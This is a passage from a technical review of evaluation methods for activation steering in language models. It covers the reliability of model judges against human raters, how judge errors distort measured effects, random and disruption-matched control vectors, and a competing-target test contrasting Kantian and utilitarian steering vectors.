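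GPT-4o also rates how well each answer does the task and flags broken text, but neither affects the steering score. One feature for property listings would score 94 out of 100 by this formula, although GPT-4o flagged 52.5% of the answers steered with it as broken. AxBench's combined score would penalise such answers.

The scales aren't interchangeable. Suppose the concept is "cat", and an answer about caring for a wooden table remarks once that the cat likes to sleep on it. Someone who applied each rubric literally might score the answer like this:

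| Scale | Wording that fits best | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | refers to the concept | 100% |
| 0 to 2 | somewhat present, but minimally | 50% |
| 0 to 100, with labels | faint | 25% |
| 0 to 4 | explicit target content | 75% |

### Human readers and a model judge on the same answers

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reports the most detailed human check. The paper introduces CCS, which removes from a steering vector the directions in which texts about other concepts also vary. The human study covers ten AxBench concepts, such as fishing, dog training and islands, with six instructions for each. It compares answers to all 60 instructions under five conditions: CCS, Linear-AcT, a difference of means, a vector built from the main directions of variation in the concept's texts, and no steering. The judge was Qwen 2.5 32B. Its software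 failed on four of the 300 answers, which left 296.

Twenty-three people each rated 17 or 18 answers from 0 to 2 without knowing the method, and nobody saw two answers to the same instruction. Each answer appeared on three screens in a fixed order, with no way back:

1. The answer alone, for fluency.
2. The answer and the instruction, for relevance.
3. The answer and the concept, for concept presence.

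This order keeps a rater who knows the concept from marking down the fluency of a text because the concept seems forced.

| Rating | Two people give the same grade | Agreement between people (AC2) | Correlation between people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |
| Instruction | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |

The first two columns of figures cover the 94 answers that more than one person rated. AC2 measures agreement, with partial credit for near misses and a correction for chance. The last column is a rank correlation over individual answers. For concept presence, 0.508 measures how well people agree with one another, and 0.548 how well the judge agrees with people. The digits 548 appear three times in these results, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

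People who rated the same answer agreed on its concept grade only slightly more than half the time, which limits how closely any judge could match them. Most answers (202 of 296) had only one rater, so the human ratings are noisy. The model's correlation of 0.548 with those ratings might be about what a second person would achieve. Computing the same correlation between pairs of raters would test this.

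The paper attributes the low correlation for fluency to the judge's stricter standard and to the lack of variation in the human ratings. People gave 77% of the answers full marks, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. Another possible cause is that the raters were told to ignore lists and headings, an instruction missing from the judge's prompt.

But people may not have agreed much on fluency either. If two raters each gave a random 77% of answers a 2 and the rest a 1, they would agree 65% of the time, close to the observed 71%. AC2 is still high because it corrects little for chance agreement when most ratings fall in one category. The human ratings may therefore be too uniform to show whether the judge rates fluency well.

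Disagreement over fluency affects the combined score because the harmonic mean gives fluency the same weight as the concept. A relevant answer that clearly contains the concept scores 2 if its fluency is 2, but 1.5 if its fluency is 1. That is the same score as a relevant answer with a fluency of 2 that only partly contains the concept, so one grade of fluency can cancel the difference between partial and clear presence. With a correlation of 0.194, the judge's low fluency grades often fall on different answers from the human ones. If the judge were instead one grade stricter on every answer, the order of the methods would mostly stay the same. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors, but not a bias against one method's style. Grades of 0 matter most, because a single 0 makes the whole score 0, and the study doesn't report how often people and the judge agreed on those.

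The judge still ranked the five methods in the same order as people did, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. CCS came first with a score of 1.01 from both, and Linear-AcT came second with 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other. People rated fluency 0.33 points higher on average than the judge did, so the matching totals for CCS may hide errors that cancel out, such as the judge scoring fluency too low and the concept too high.

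A noisy judge can still rank two methods correctly when one leads by at least 0.35, but it might not when the lead is as small as FLAS's 0.022 over prompting on the 9B model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased, and they report statistical tests across concepts to show that their comparisons are stable. Those tests estimate how much a result depends on which concepts were sampled, so they would not detect a judge that favoured one method on every concept.

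The ten concepts were also among the easier ones to judge. The study left out code and mathematics so that ordinary readers could rate the answers. It also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because successful steering towards them looks the same as broken text. The judge may do worse on these excluded concepts. Even with the easier concepts, raters tended to mark an answer down when the concept didn't belong in it, until they were told to ignore that.

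### Related concepts that count as the target

A judge can also follow its instructions and still measure the wrong thing. The irregular curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined came from steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil". It rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge, Gemma 3 12B, had a permissive prompt that didn't define the concept, so it accepted words like "cold" and "sad" as evidence of the concept.

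They then wrote a stricter prompt with examples that should count, such as cruelty and revenge, and examples that shouldn't, such as "guilt shame regret darkness winter grief". They also told the judge to answer yes only if malicious harm was the dominant meaning, and to answer no to gibberish. They report that this "substantially" reduced the early rise, but they only plot the curve and don't give a number for the reduction. The curve for "joy" also became smoother when they gave the judge examples.

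The new prompt changed several things at once, so the improvement may come from the negative examples, the higher threshold or the rule about gibberish. The researchers revised the prompt after seeing a curve that didn't have the S shape their theory predicted, and the new curve fitted the theory better. Their reason for the revision is convincing, since "sad" doesn't mean evil, but revising a judge this way is risky because a researcher could keep adjusting it until it produced the expected result. Keeping the prompt unchanged while applying it to other models and concepts would guard against this.

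With the permissive prompt, a vector that made the text gloomier in general would have looked like a vector for evil. Tan and colleagues try to prevent such errors by telling GPT-4o, for each of their 17 concepts, what is not enough to show that the concept is present. For "cat", words such as "fur", "tail" or "mysterious" don't count on their own. For Portuguese, neither Portuguese names nor text in Spanish or Italian counts.

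### Agreement between judges

Robertson and colleagues ran the largest comparison of judges. They steered Gemma 3 27B towards 20 concepts, such as "maritime" and "hedging", at 39 combinations of layer and strength, and also collected answers to prompts that asked for each concept. Three judges then scored the same 88,000 answers from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Average concept score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.2 |
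| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 40.1 |

Changing only the judge moves the average score by 19 points, so a score of 50 in one paper and 60 in another may describe equally successful steering. Within the study, the judges mostly agreed on which settings worked better. Their average scores for each setting correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 between pairs of judges.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.548 between people and the judge in the human study, but the two results are compatible because ranking these settings is easier than grading a single answer. Each average covers at least 100 answers, so random errors largely cancel, and the settings probably range from almost no effect to a very strong one.

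The judges agreed less on which setting was best. All three chose the same layer and strength for 9 of the 20 concepts, two agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. Two people who tune the same intervention with different judges will therefore often choose different settings.

Gemma 3 12B, the judge that gives the highest scores, belongs to the same model family as the steered model. It may score all texts generously, or it may give higher scores to texts that resemble its own. Robertson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B, so the three judges could score those answers to help distinguish the two explanations. If the gap between Gemma's scores and the others' were much smaller, that would suggest a family preference.

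Their results also suggest that judges don't fully separate a concept from the quality of the text. When they asked for a concept in the prompt, without changing any activations, "professional" answers averaged 91.7 for coherence and "apathetic" ones 45.5. Some of the apathetic answers may have been incoherent, but the judge may also have scored a lack of interest as incoherence. If so, a combined score would penalise an intervention for inducing apathy.

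Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared four judges and found that three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, gave similar curves, while a small base model with 0.6 billion parameters was unreliable. The agreement among the three doesn't show that they are right, because models from all three families can count "sad" as evil if the prompt says that any word linked to the concept is enough.

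### The arithmetic of judge errors

Suppose a judge answers yes to 90% of the texts that contain a concept (its sensitivity) and to 10% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). If p is the true share of texts with the concept, then

observed share = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

An observed share of 0.40 therefore means a true share of (0.40 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.375. In general,

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

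With these error rates, every measured difference between two conditions is 0.8 times the true difference. A true rise from 0.05 to 0.45 is measured as a rise from 0.14 to 0.46, a difference of 0.32 instead of 0.40. Errors of this kind make an intervention look weaker than it is, but they don't change which of two interventions looks better.

Ratios behave differently, which matters for concept removal. If an intervention lowers the true share from 0.05 to zero, this judge's score falls from 0.14 to 0.10, so 71% of the score remains even though removal was perfect. The problem is worst for rare concepts. If the true share starts at 0.40 instead, the score falls from 0.42 to 0.10, and 24% remains. Fereidouni and colleagues measured removal by such a ratio, so false positives may account for some of the concept score that remained in their tests.

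The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on steered and unsteered texts. In the following invented example, steering changes these rates in the last two rows.

| Texts | True share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Steered, same error rates | 45% | 90% | 10% | 46% |
| Steered, judge accepts related words | 5% | 90% | 50% | 52% |
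| Steered, judge rejects repetitive text | 45% | 40% | 10% | 24% |

The intervention in the third row doesn't induce the concept, but it gets the highest score. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on unsteered text would give an estimated true share of 52.5%, when the actual share is 5%. The intervention in the last row works as well as the one in the second, but its texts are repetitive, so the judge misses the concept in most of the texts that contain it.

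A low score on unsteered text is weak evidence that the judge will give few false positives on steered text. When Dixon and colleagues repeated the seven-concept test, unsteered Gemma texts averaged 0.018, so the judge's average false-positive rate on those texts can't have been much above 2%. But few ordinary stories contain anything close to a balloon or a church. Steered texts are much more likely to contain a near miss, such as an inflatable toy or a priest.

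### Checks that a careful study reports

Directly measuring a judge's error rates requires human labels, and these have to cover steered texts. The labelled sample should include texts from every method, at both low and high strengths, and texts the judge rejected as well as texts it accepted. Robertson and colleagues checked several hundred ratings by hand but didn't report an error rate, and Tan and colleagues leave human validation to future work.

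A small sample leaves the judge's error rates uncertain. If people find no trace of the concept in 100 steered texts and the judge marks 10 of them as containing it, the false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. With a sensitivity of 90%, an observed share of 0.40 would then mean a true share between about 0.32 and 0.40. That is precise enough to detect a large effect, but not to distinguish two methods that differ by a few percentage points. More than one person should label each text, since people often disagree about whether a concept is present.

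Hard negatives, which are texts that are close to the concept but shouldn't count as containing it, test the judge where it is most likely to fail. For "evil" these could be sad but harmless texts, and for "cloud", texts about cloud computing. Some hard negatives should be as repetitive as strongly steered output. Researchers also have to decide in advance whether a page that only repeats "balloon" contains the concept, because the judge prompts in use differ on this.

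A second judge is most informative if it comes from a different family than both the first judge and the steered model. It should also differ from the model that wrote the training examples. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example answers and judged the results, so a vector that captured GPT-4o-mini's style might get higher ratings for that reason alone.

Blinding matters most for people. Raters shouldn't know which method produced a text, and whoever writes the judge's prompt should finish it before seeing the scores of the steered texts. If those scores reveal a fault in the prompt, as they did for "evil", the researchers can correct it and test it again on texts they haven't used before.

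## Comparison with random and equally disruptive interventions

Any large change to the activations alters the output somehow, so even with a perfectly accurate judge, part of a change in the concept score may be unrelated to the vector's direction. To measure that part, researchers repeat the experiment with control vectors not built for the concept. In November 2026, Raj tested three kinds of control and found that none had much effect on average, but in several other experiments the controls changed the outcome too.

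### Behaviour-capability frontiers

Raj used CAA, which adds a difference of means, to steer four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The targets were seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each test question has two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The score is the probability of the first answer when only these two count:

score = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

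Here z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the two answers. The gain is the change in this score in the intended direction, so steering away from sycophancy has a positive gain if the sycophantic answer becomes less likely.

A behaviour-capability frontier shows the largest gain in a behaviour that steering can achieve for a given loss of ability. Raj first chose a layer for each behaviour based only on the gains, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at that layer. For each strength, Raj computed a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Raj allowed a strength if all three bounds stayed within a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and used the allowed strength with the largest gain as the operating point.

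For example, suppose a strength of 0.5 has a gain of 0.05 and a worst bound of a 0.8-point loss, a strength of 1 has a gain of 0.11 and a worst bound of a 2.5-point loss, and a strength of 1.5 has a gain of 0.18 and a worst bound of a 6-point loss. The chosen strength is then 0.5 under the 1% budget and 1 under the 3% and 5% budgets.

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases for each budget. With a 1% budget, not steering was the best choice in 32 of them. This budget is stricter than it looks because the lower bound on the change in accuracy also reflects sampling error. For example, if steering corrects 30 of 1,500 answers and makes 30 others wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound is about one point below zero.

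The three budgets together gave 109 different operating points, which Raj then tested unchanged on new questions. The average gain was 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings, so choosing the best settings hardly inflated the result.

At the 3% budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that the budget doesn't cover. The interventions were therefore still disruptive, so the gains needed checking against controls.

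### What each control rules out

For each operating point, Raj drew 20 control vectors of each kind.

The first kind of control is a vector in a random direction with the same length as the steering vector. It tests whether the behaviour changed merely because the hidden state moved that far. If so, random vectors would work as well as the steering vector.

The second kind comes from shuffled labels. For each pair of contrastive examples, a coin flip determines whether the example with the behaviour and the one without it swap labels. Everything else stays the same, including the texts, the layer and the averaging, so these vectors would reproduce any effect of the extraction procedure. But shuffling removes every consistent difference between the two sets, including unintended ones such as sentence length. A steering vector could therefore outperform this control because of sentence length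 alone, or because of a generic shift that only a comparison with vectors for related concepts would reveal.

The third kind of control has a random direction but disrupts the model as much as the steering vector does. It is useful because vectors of the same length can do different amounts of damage. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) steered Gemma 2 9B towards explaining things by analogy. The combined quality score rose from 3.22 to 3.94 at a strength of 1, then collapsed at strengths of 1.5 and above. Random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22 up to a strength of 2, so they didn't control for the damage at high strengths.

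Luo and colleagues proposed matching controls by disruption instead, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions without steering (p) and with it (q):

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and steering changes this to 29% and 71%, D is about 0.1. For a small push of strength c along a vector v of length 1,

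D ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

where the matrix F measures how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Vectors of equal length have the same c, but vᵀFv can differ greatly between them. Matching D removes this difference, so what remains is how well each vector lines up with the behaviour.

Raj measured D on 48 prompts about the six behaviours other than the target, then scaled each random vector until its D was within 10% of the steering vector's. This worked for 94.7% of the random vectors overall, but only 82% of those in Mistral 7B.

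Matching D also has limits. Two interventions with the same D change the predictions by the same amount, but one may make the model use synonyms while the other makes it produce gibberish. Matching D also works poorly for conditional methods such as GAPS. These methods have little effect on unrelated text, so a control matched to that effect would barely affect the model and would be easy to beat.

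### Results at the 109 operating points

The steering vectors had average gains of 0.081 to 0.168 across the four models. The table shows the corresponding range for the controls and how often the steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

| Control | Average gain in the four models | Points where steering beat the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 (96%) |
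| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 (72%) |
| Same disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 (84%) |

The near-zero averages do not establish that individual random vectors have little effect, because a random draw is as likely to produce a vector as its exact opposite. If one raises the score by 0.2 and the other lowers it by 0.2, the average is zero even though both effects are large. The averages do rule out an effect shared by all the random vectors, such as damage that moves all answers towards 50%.

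The last column is more informative because it depends on how widely the individual controls vary. But with only 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest. A steering vector no different from its controls would beat all 20 about one time in 21 (4.8%), so no single operating point provides strong evidence. Raj therefore treats these percentages as descriptive rather than significance tests.

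The points are much more convincing taken together, because chance would produce only about 5 to 10 successes in 109, far fewer than even the 79 successes against shuffled labels. But the points aren't independent, because they come from the same 28 vectors (one for each model and behaviour), used at different strengths and with both signs. If the interval around 0.124 was calculated as if the points were independent, it is too narrow.

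The controls also cover only the questions with two fixed answers. When Raj had the models write their own answers, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Because both directions raised the score by about the same amount, the increase looks more like a side effect of changing the activations than like control over hallucination. Steering with the same random vectors on these prompts would test this.

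### Why random directions are easy to beat

The cosine between two vectors measures how closely they line up, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. If one of those axes is the direction that the model uses for a concept, a random vector's cosine with it is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

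If the effect of adding a vector is proportional to this overlap, a random vector has less than 2% of the effect of a perfectly aligned one of the same length. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.1 would have six times the typical random effect, even though 99% of its squared length would be unrelated to the concept. A larger effect than random vectors of the same length therefore shows that the direction matters, but the steering vector can still be a poor match for the concept.

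Outperforming a random direction is easy, but reporting the result as a ratio can make it look impressive. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed single directions from hidden states and measured how much less clearly the final layer separated texts with a concept from texts without it. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio was about 2,550. But the random direction's effect is inversely proportional to the width of the hidden state, so doubling the width doubles the ratio even if the concept direction's effect stays the same. Henry therefore doesn't treat the ratio as a measure of effect size.

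Luo and colleagues measured how much different controls overlap with a real steering vector. They steered Qwen3 14B against sycophancy and drew 320 controls of each kind, all with a D of about 0.1. Controls of one kind were random combinations of the eight main directions along which the model's activations vary. The steering vector changed the behaviour score by 4.23.

| Control | Spread of cosines with the steering vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effects | Controls above 4.23 |
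|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within main directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Even the random vectors in the first row could have more than half the effect of the steering vector, though they are almost perpendicular to it. This is probably because most random directions hardly affect the predictions, so a random vector has to be much longer to reach the same D. If so, matching by disruption is a harder test than matching by length. That fits Raj's results, where steering beat the length-matched controls at 105 operating points and the disruption-matched controls at 92.

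Shuffling the labels leaves a surprising amount of the original vector in place. The coin flips rarely balance exactly, and the surplus points along the original direction or directly against it. Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem. The surplus becomes smaller, but so does the rest of the vector, and scaling the vector back up restores both. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is approximately

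A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, A would be 1, and each shuffled vector would be either the original or its opposite. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.577.

All four shuffled vectors that beat the original had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8. A steering vector can therefore fail this test because some of the controls are near copies of it. This may also explain why Raj's vectors did worst against shuffled labels. In the experiment with Qwen3, about one shuffled vector in 20 had a cosine similarity with the original above 0.87, so a set of 20 would often include a near copy. Reporting these similarities with the effects would show when this has happened, and computing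 them requires no extra model runs.

### Experiments where the controls had an effect

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested vectors for simple language tasks. They built each vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten correct examples of the task. They then added it at one layer on prompts with scrambled examples and measured how far it restored the right answer. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as replacing the last token's hidden states, at that layer and every later one, with those from the prompt with correct examples.

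In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.824, and no control of the same length scored above 0.085. In Qwen, the vector for turning the present tense into the past scored 0.544, but three structured controls scored 0.612 to 0.665. Two of them came from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, so their success isn't surprising. The third was a vector for a different task. A random vector scored only 0.175, so comparing against it alone would have made the task vector look specific.

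The Qwen vector may have been less specific because it was relatively longer. It was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states on correct and scrambled prompts, compared with 26 times in Llama. Each model also had a different task, so the cause could be the model, the task or the vector's relative length. Running both tasks on both models at several strengths would separate these. When scaled to the length of the typical difference, neither vector had much effect (0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama).

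A random vector can also change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 3.1 32B as it wrote stories, aiming to change the share of "social" events, which are events that change the relationships between characters. They wrote 100 stories under each condition and had a language model label the events. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector lowered the share by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The table shows how this affects the results for the steering vector.

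| Strength | Steering vector | Change from unsteered | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | added | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| 16 | subtracted | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | added | +26.1 | +33.9 |
| 32 | subtracted | −32.7 | −24.9 |

Steering with a random vector produced about a quarter of the apparent suppression. Induction looks stronger when compared with the random vector than with no steering. It is hard to say which comparison is fairer, because Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, and another might have made the concept more common instead of less.

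Their pilot with Gemma 4 31B shows again that a random vector of equal length is a poor control for damage. At a strength of 16, adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the share of social events by 23.7 points, because all 60 stories had degenerated until they contained no events, and such stories score zero. None of the stories steered with a random vector of the same length degenerated. Someone who had neither read the stories nor tried the opposite sign would have concluded that subtracting the vector specifically suppressed social events.

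*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found that random vectors were neutral controls for language steering in some models but not in others. In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters in the answers Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. But random vectors shifted some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. These models may default to English when something disturbs their choice of language. Deleting the language direction at the last layer of the 2B model also moved its answers towards English.

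In both the story and language experiments, the random vectors reduced something the model would otherwise have produced. Controls are therefore especially important for concept negation.

### Reporting the excess over controls

Because controls aren't always neutral, a steered score needs more than an unsteered score beside it. A careful report gives the effect of the steering vector, the average and spread of the control effects, and how many controls did at least as well. The last of these gives a p-value:

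p = (1 + controls with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of controls)

With n controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 controls and 0.09 for ten. Luo and colleagues began with 100 controls of each of three kinds, which they found was too few. They required significance at the 1% level and corrected for testing three kinds of control, which triples the smallest possible p-value. With 100 controls of each kind, that value is 3/101, or 0.030, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 299. With 320, their steering vector passed against both kinds of random control (p = 0.009) but not against shuffled labels (p = 0.016).

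They also required that nearly every question benefit more from the vector than from the controls, and the vector failed this test against all three kinds of control. To check that an intervention could pass, they ran the full procedure on a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. That vector passed in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The controls should get the same tuning as the steering vector. Raj chose each layer to suit the steering vector and reused it for the controls, which puts the controls at a disadvantage. Tuning matters even more when a method learns something besides a direction. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely steered successfully at a fixed strength but could work well when the strength depended on the context. The learned strengths can then account for much of a method's success, and comparing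 the method with a fixed-strength control would make the direction seem responsible for that success.

Finally, an advantage over random controls applies only to the conditions tested. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures, in standardised units, how far the effect of CAA vectors exceeds that of five random vectors of the same length. The excess averaged 4.94 with the answers in their original form and 0.00 with the answers reversed. With the original answers, it hardly varied with the choice of random vector (4.84 to 5.06), so more random controls would not have revealed that the excess depended on the form of the answers.

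## The competing-target test: telling a concept from its near relatives

A vector for Kantian ethics can beat random and shuffled-label controls just by making a model moralise more. In October 2026, Xu and Sun introduced a control for this, the competing-target test, which compares a vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept. They found that vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning had almost the same effect, while vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had clearly different effects.

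### How shared effects cancel

Kantian ethics judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. To run the test, a researcher builds a vector for each framework from the same situations and by the same recipe, then scores every steered answer for both frameworks. If Y_K(v) is the average Kantian score of answers steered with v, then

specificity for K = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

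The specificity for U is Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K), and the test reports the average of the two.

Suppose both vectors make a model moralise, which raises both scores by 0.20, and each vector adds another 0.02 to the score for its own framework:

| Intervention | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random vector | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Kantian vector | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.60 | 0.62 |

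The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by only 0.02 more than the utilitarian vector does, although its 0.22 advantage over the random vector looks like good control. The 0.22 includes the effect of making the model moralise, which the random vector doesn't do. Both framework vectors make the model moralise, so comparing them removes that effect.

The cancellation works only if the moralising part of each vector affects a given score equally. If the Kantian vector's moralising raised both scores by 0.30 instead of 0.20, the specificity for K would be 0.10 too high and the specificity for U would be 0.10 too low. Averaging the two specificities removes this error, but some error remains if the two scores also respond differently to moralising. For example, if the utilitarian score responded half as strongly, the errors would be +0.10 and −0.05, and the average would be 0.025 too high.

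Earlier evaluations used "specificity" differently. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether an intervention leaves related properties unchanged. By that standard, a Kantian vector that lowers the utilitarian score has a side effect. In the competing-target test, the same drop counts in the vector's favour, because asking for Kantian reasoning also means asking for less utilitarian reasoning.

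### Testing for the absence of a useful effect

Xu and Sun needed a way to show that two vectors have the same effect. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a study may find no significant difference only because it is too small to detect one, as Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets the smallest effect that matters, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large. The method comes from drug research, where it can show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

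Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a pair of vectors as equivalent if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its specificity was below this margin and a second test agreed. An estimate of 0.03 with an upper bound of 0.05 would count as negligible, even if it were significantly above zero, while the same estimate with an upper bound of 0.20 would be inconclusive.

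### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

Xu and Sun ran Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B on moral dilemmas from two public collections. Each dilemma came with either a neutral instruction to make a decision and explain it briefly, or an instruction to apply a particular framework. They recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 20 and computed vectors from the difference between the states under the two instructions.

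They built 48 vectors for each model, one for every combination of two frameworks, two collections, two samples of dilemmas, two positions for the instruction (before or after the dilemma) and three recipes. The recipes were the difference of means, the main direction of the differences, and a classifier's weights. The three recipes produced nearly the same vectors, with cosines of 0.97 or more between them, so they hardly count as separate methods.

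The test used eight dilemmas that played no part in building the vectors. A model judge, Qwen 3.5 27B, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were whether it used the framework's standard, whether it applied that standard to the situation and whether it based its conclusion on it. The total was divided by six, so the margin of 1/12 is half a point out of six.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
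|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of naming the framework in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound for any steering setting | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pairs with identical answers, lower strength | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Pairs with identical answers, higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompting separated the frameworks almost completely, raising one score and lowering the other. The vectors changed both scores alike, and specificity was below the margin for all six combinations of recipe and strength in every model. For the difference of means at the higher strength, the result held on two further panels of eight and sixteen dilemmas. Over all 32 dilemmas, the average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen. Llama's 95% interval (0.006 to 0.037) excludes zero, so its two vectors differ slightly, but by far less than the margin.

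The identical answers are useful evidence because they don't depend on the judge. When the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce the same text, any judge that scores the same text consistently will find zero specificity. But in Qwen, about two thirds of the identical pairs also matched the unsteered answer, so in those cases neither vector had changed the answer.

This points to a weakness of the main experiment, which added the vectors at low strengths. The higher strength was between a sixth and a half of α = 1, the strength that adds the full difference of means. Two vectors that barely change an answer will pass an equivalence test whatever concepts they represent. None of the settings met Xu and Sun's own criteria for a useful intervention, which included raising the target score by at least 1/12. The results at higher strengths are therefore more informative about what the vectors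 control, although they are less precise.

The judge may also have left little room for improvement. In one published example, OLMo answers as a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. The unsteered answer recommends following the school's policy, because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. It scored 0.83 for both frameworks, which seems high for an answer that doesn't develop either one. Naming Kantian ethics in the prompt changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83, and the two steered answers differed from the unsteered one mainly in their last few phrases.

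A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on the category of every prompting condition and every difference-of-means setting it scored. Their Kantian scores for individual answers, though, correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. The judges can clearly detect the large effect of prompting, but they might miss a subtle shift towards Kantian reasoning.

### The shared and specific parts of a vector

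Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s and a specific part d:

v₁ = s + d and v₂ = s − d

where s = (v₁ + v₂)/2 and d = (v₁ − v₂)/2. For example, if v₁ = (3.87, 1) and v₂ = (3.87, −1), then s = (3.87, 0) and d = (0, 1). Both vectors have length 4 and d has length 1, so d carries 1/16 of the squared length, or 6.25%. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c,

share of squared length in d = (1 − c)/2

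The cosine in the example is 0.875, which gives the same 6.25%. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, so d accounted for 5% to 8% of their squared length.

Xu and Sun found that even the position of the instruction changed a vector more than the choice of framework did. Vectors that differed only in whether the instruction came before or after the dilemma had average cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.84.

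Two vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine, because vectors built from few examples are noisy. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors from synthetic stories. With eight stories on each side, the typical cosine between two vectors for the same concept was only 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories. This noise would make d look larger than it is, but it had little effect on the ethics vectors, where two samples of dilemmas gave vectors with cosines of 0.98 to 0.99.

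To find out what s represents, Xu and Sun compared it with the effects of two other additions to the prompt. It aligned more closely with a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with a filler paragraph unrelated to morality. Vectors for three other ethical theories also shared s. But s isn't purely ethical, because it had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the shared part of vectors for an economic and a legal perspective. It may therefore be closer to a general request to answer from some theoretical perspective.

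### Steering along the specific part

A small d could still have a large effect if the model is very sensitive to it. To check this, Xu and Sun steered with the difference between the two framework vectors, which points along d. They measured how much further the target score moved than the competing score, and divided that gap by the same gap under prompting.

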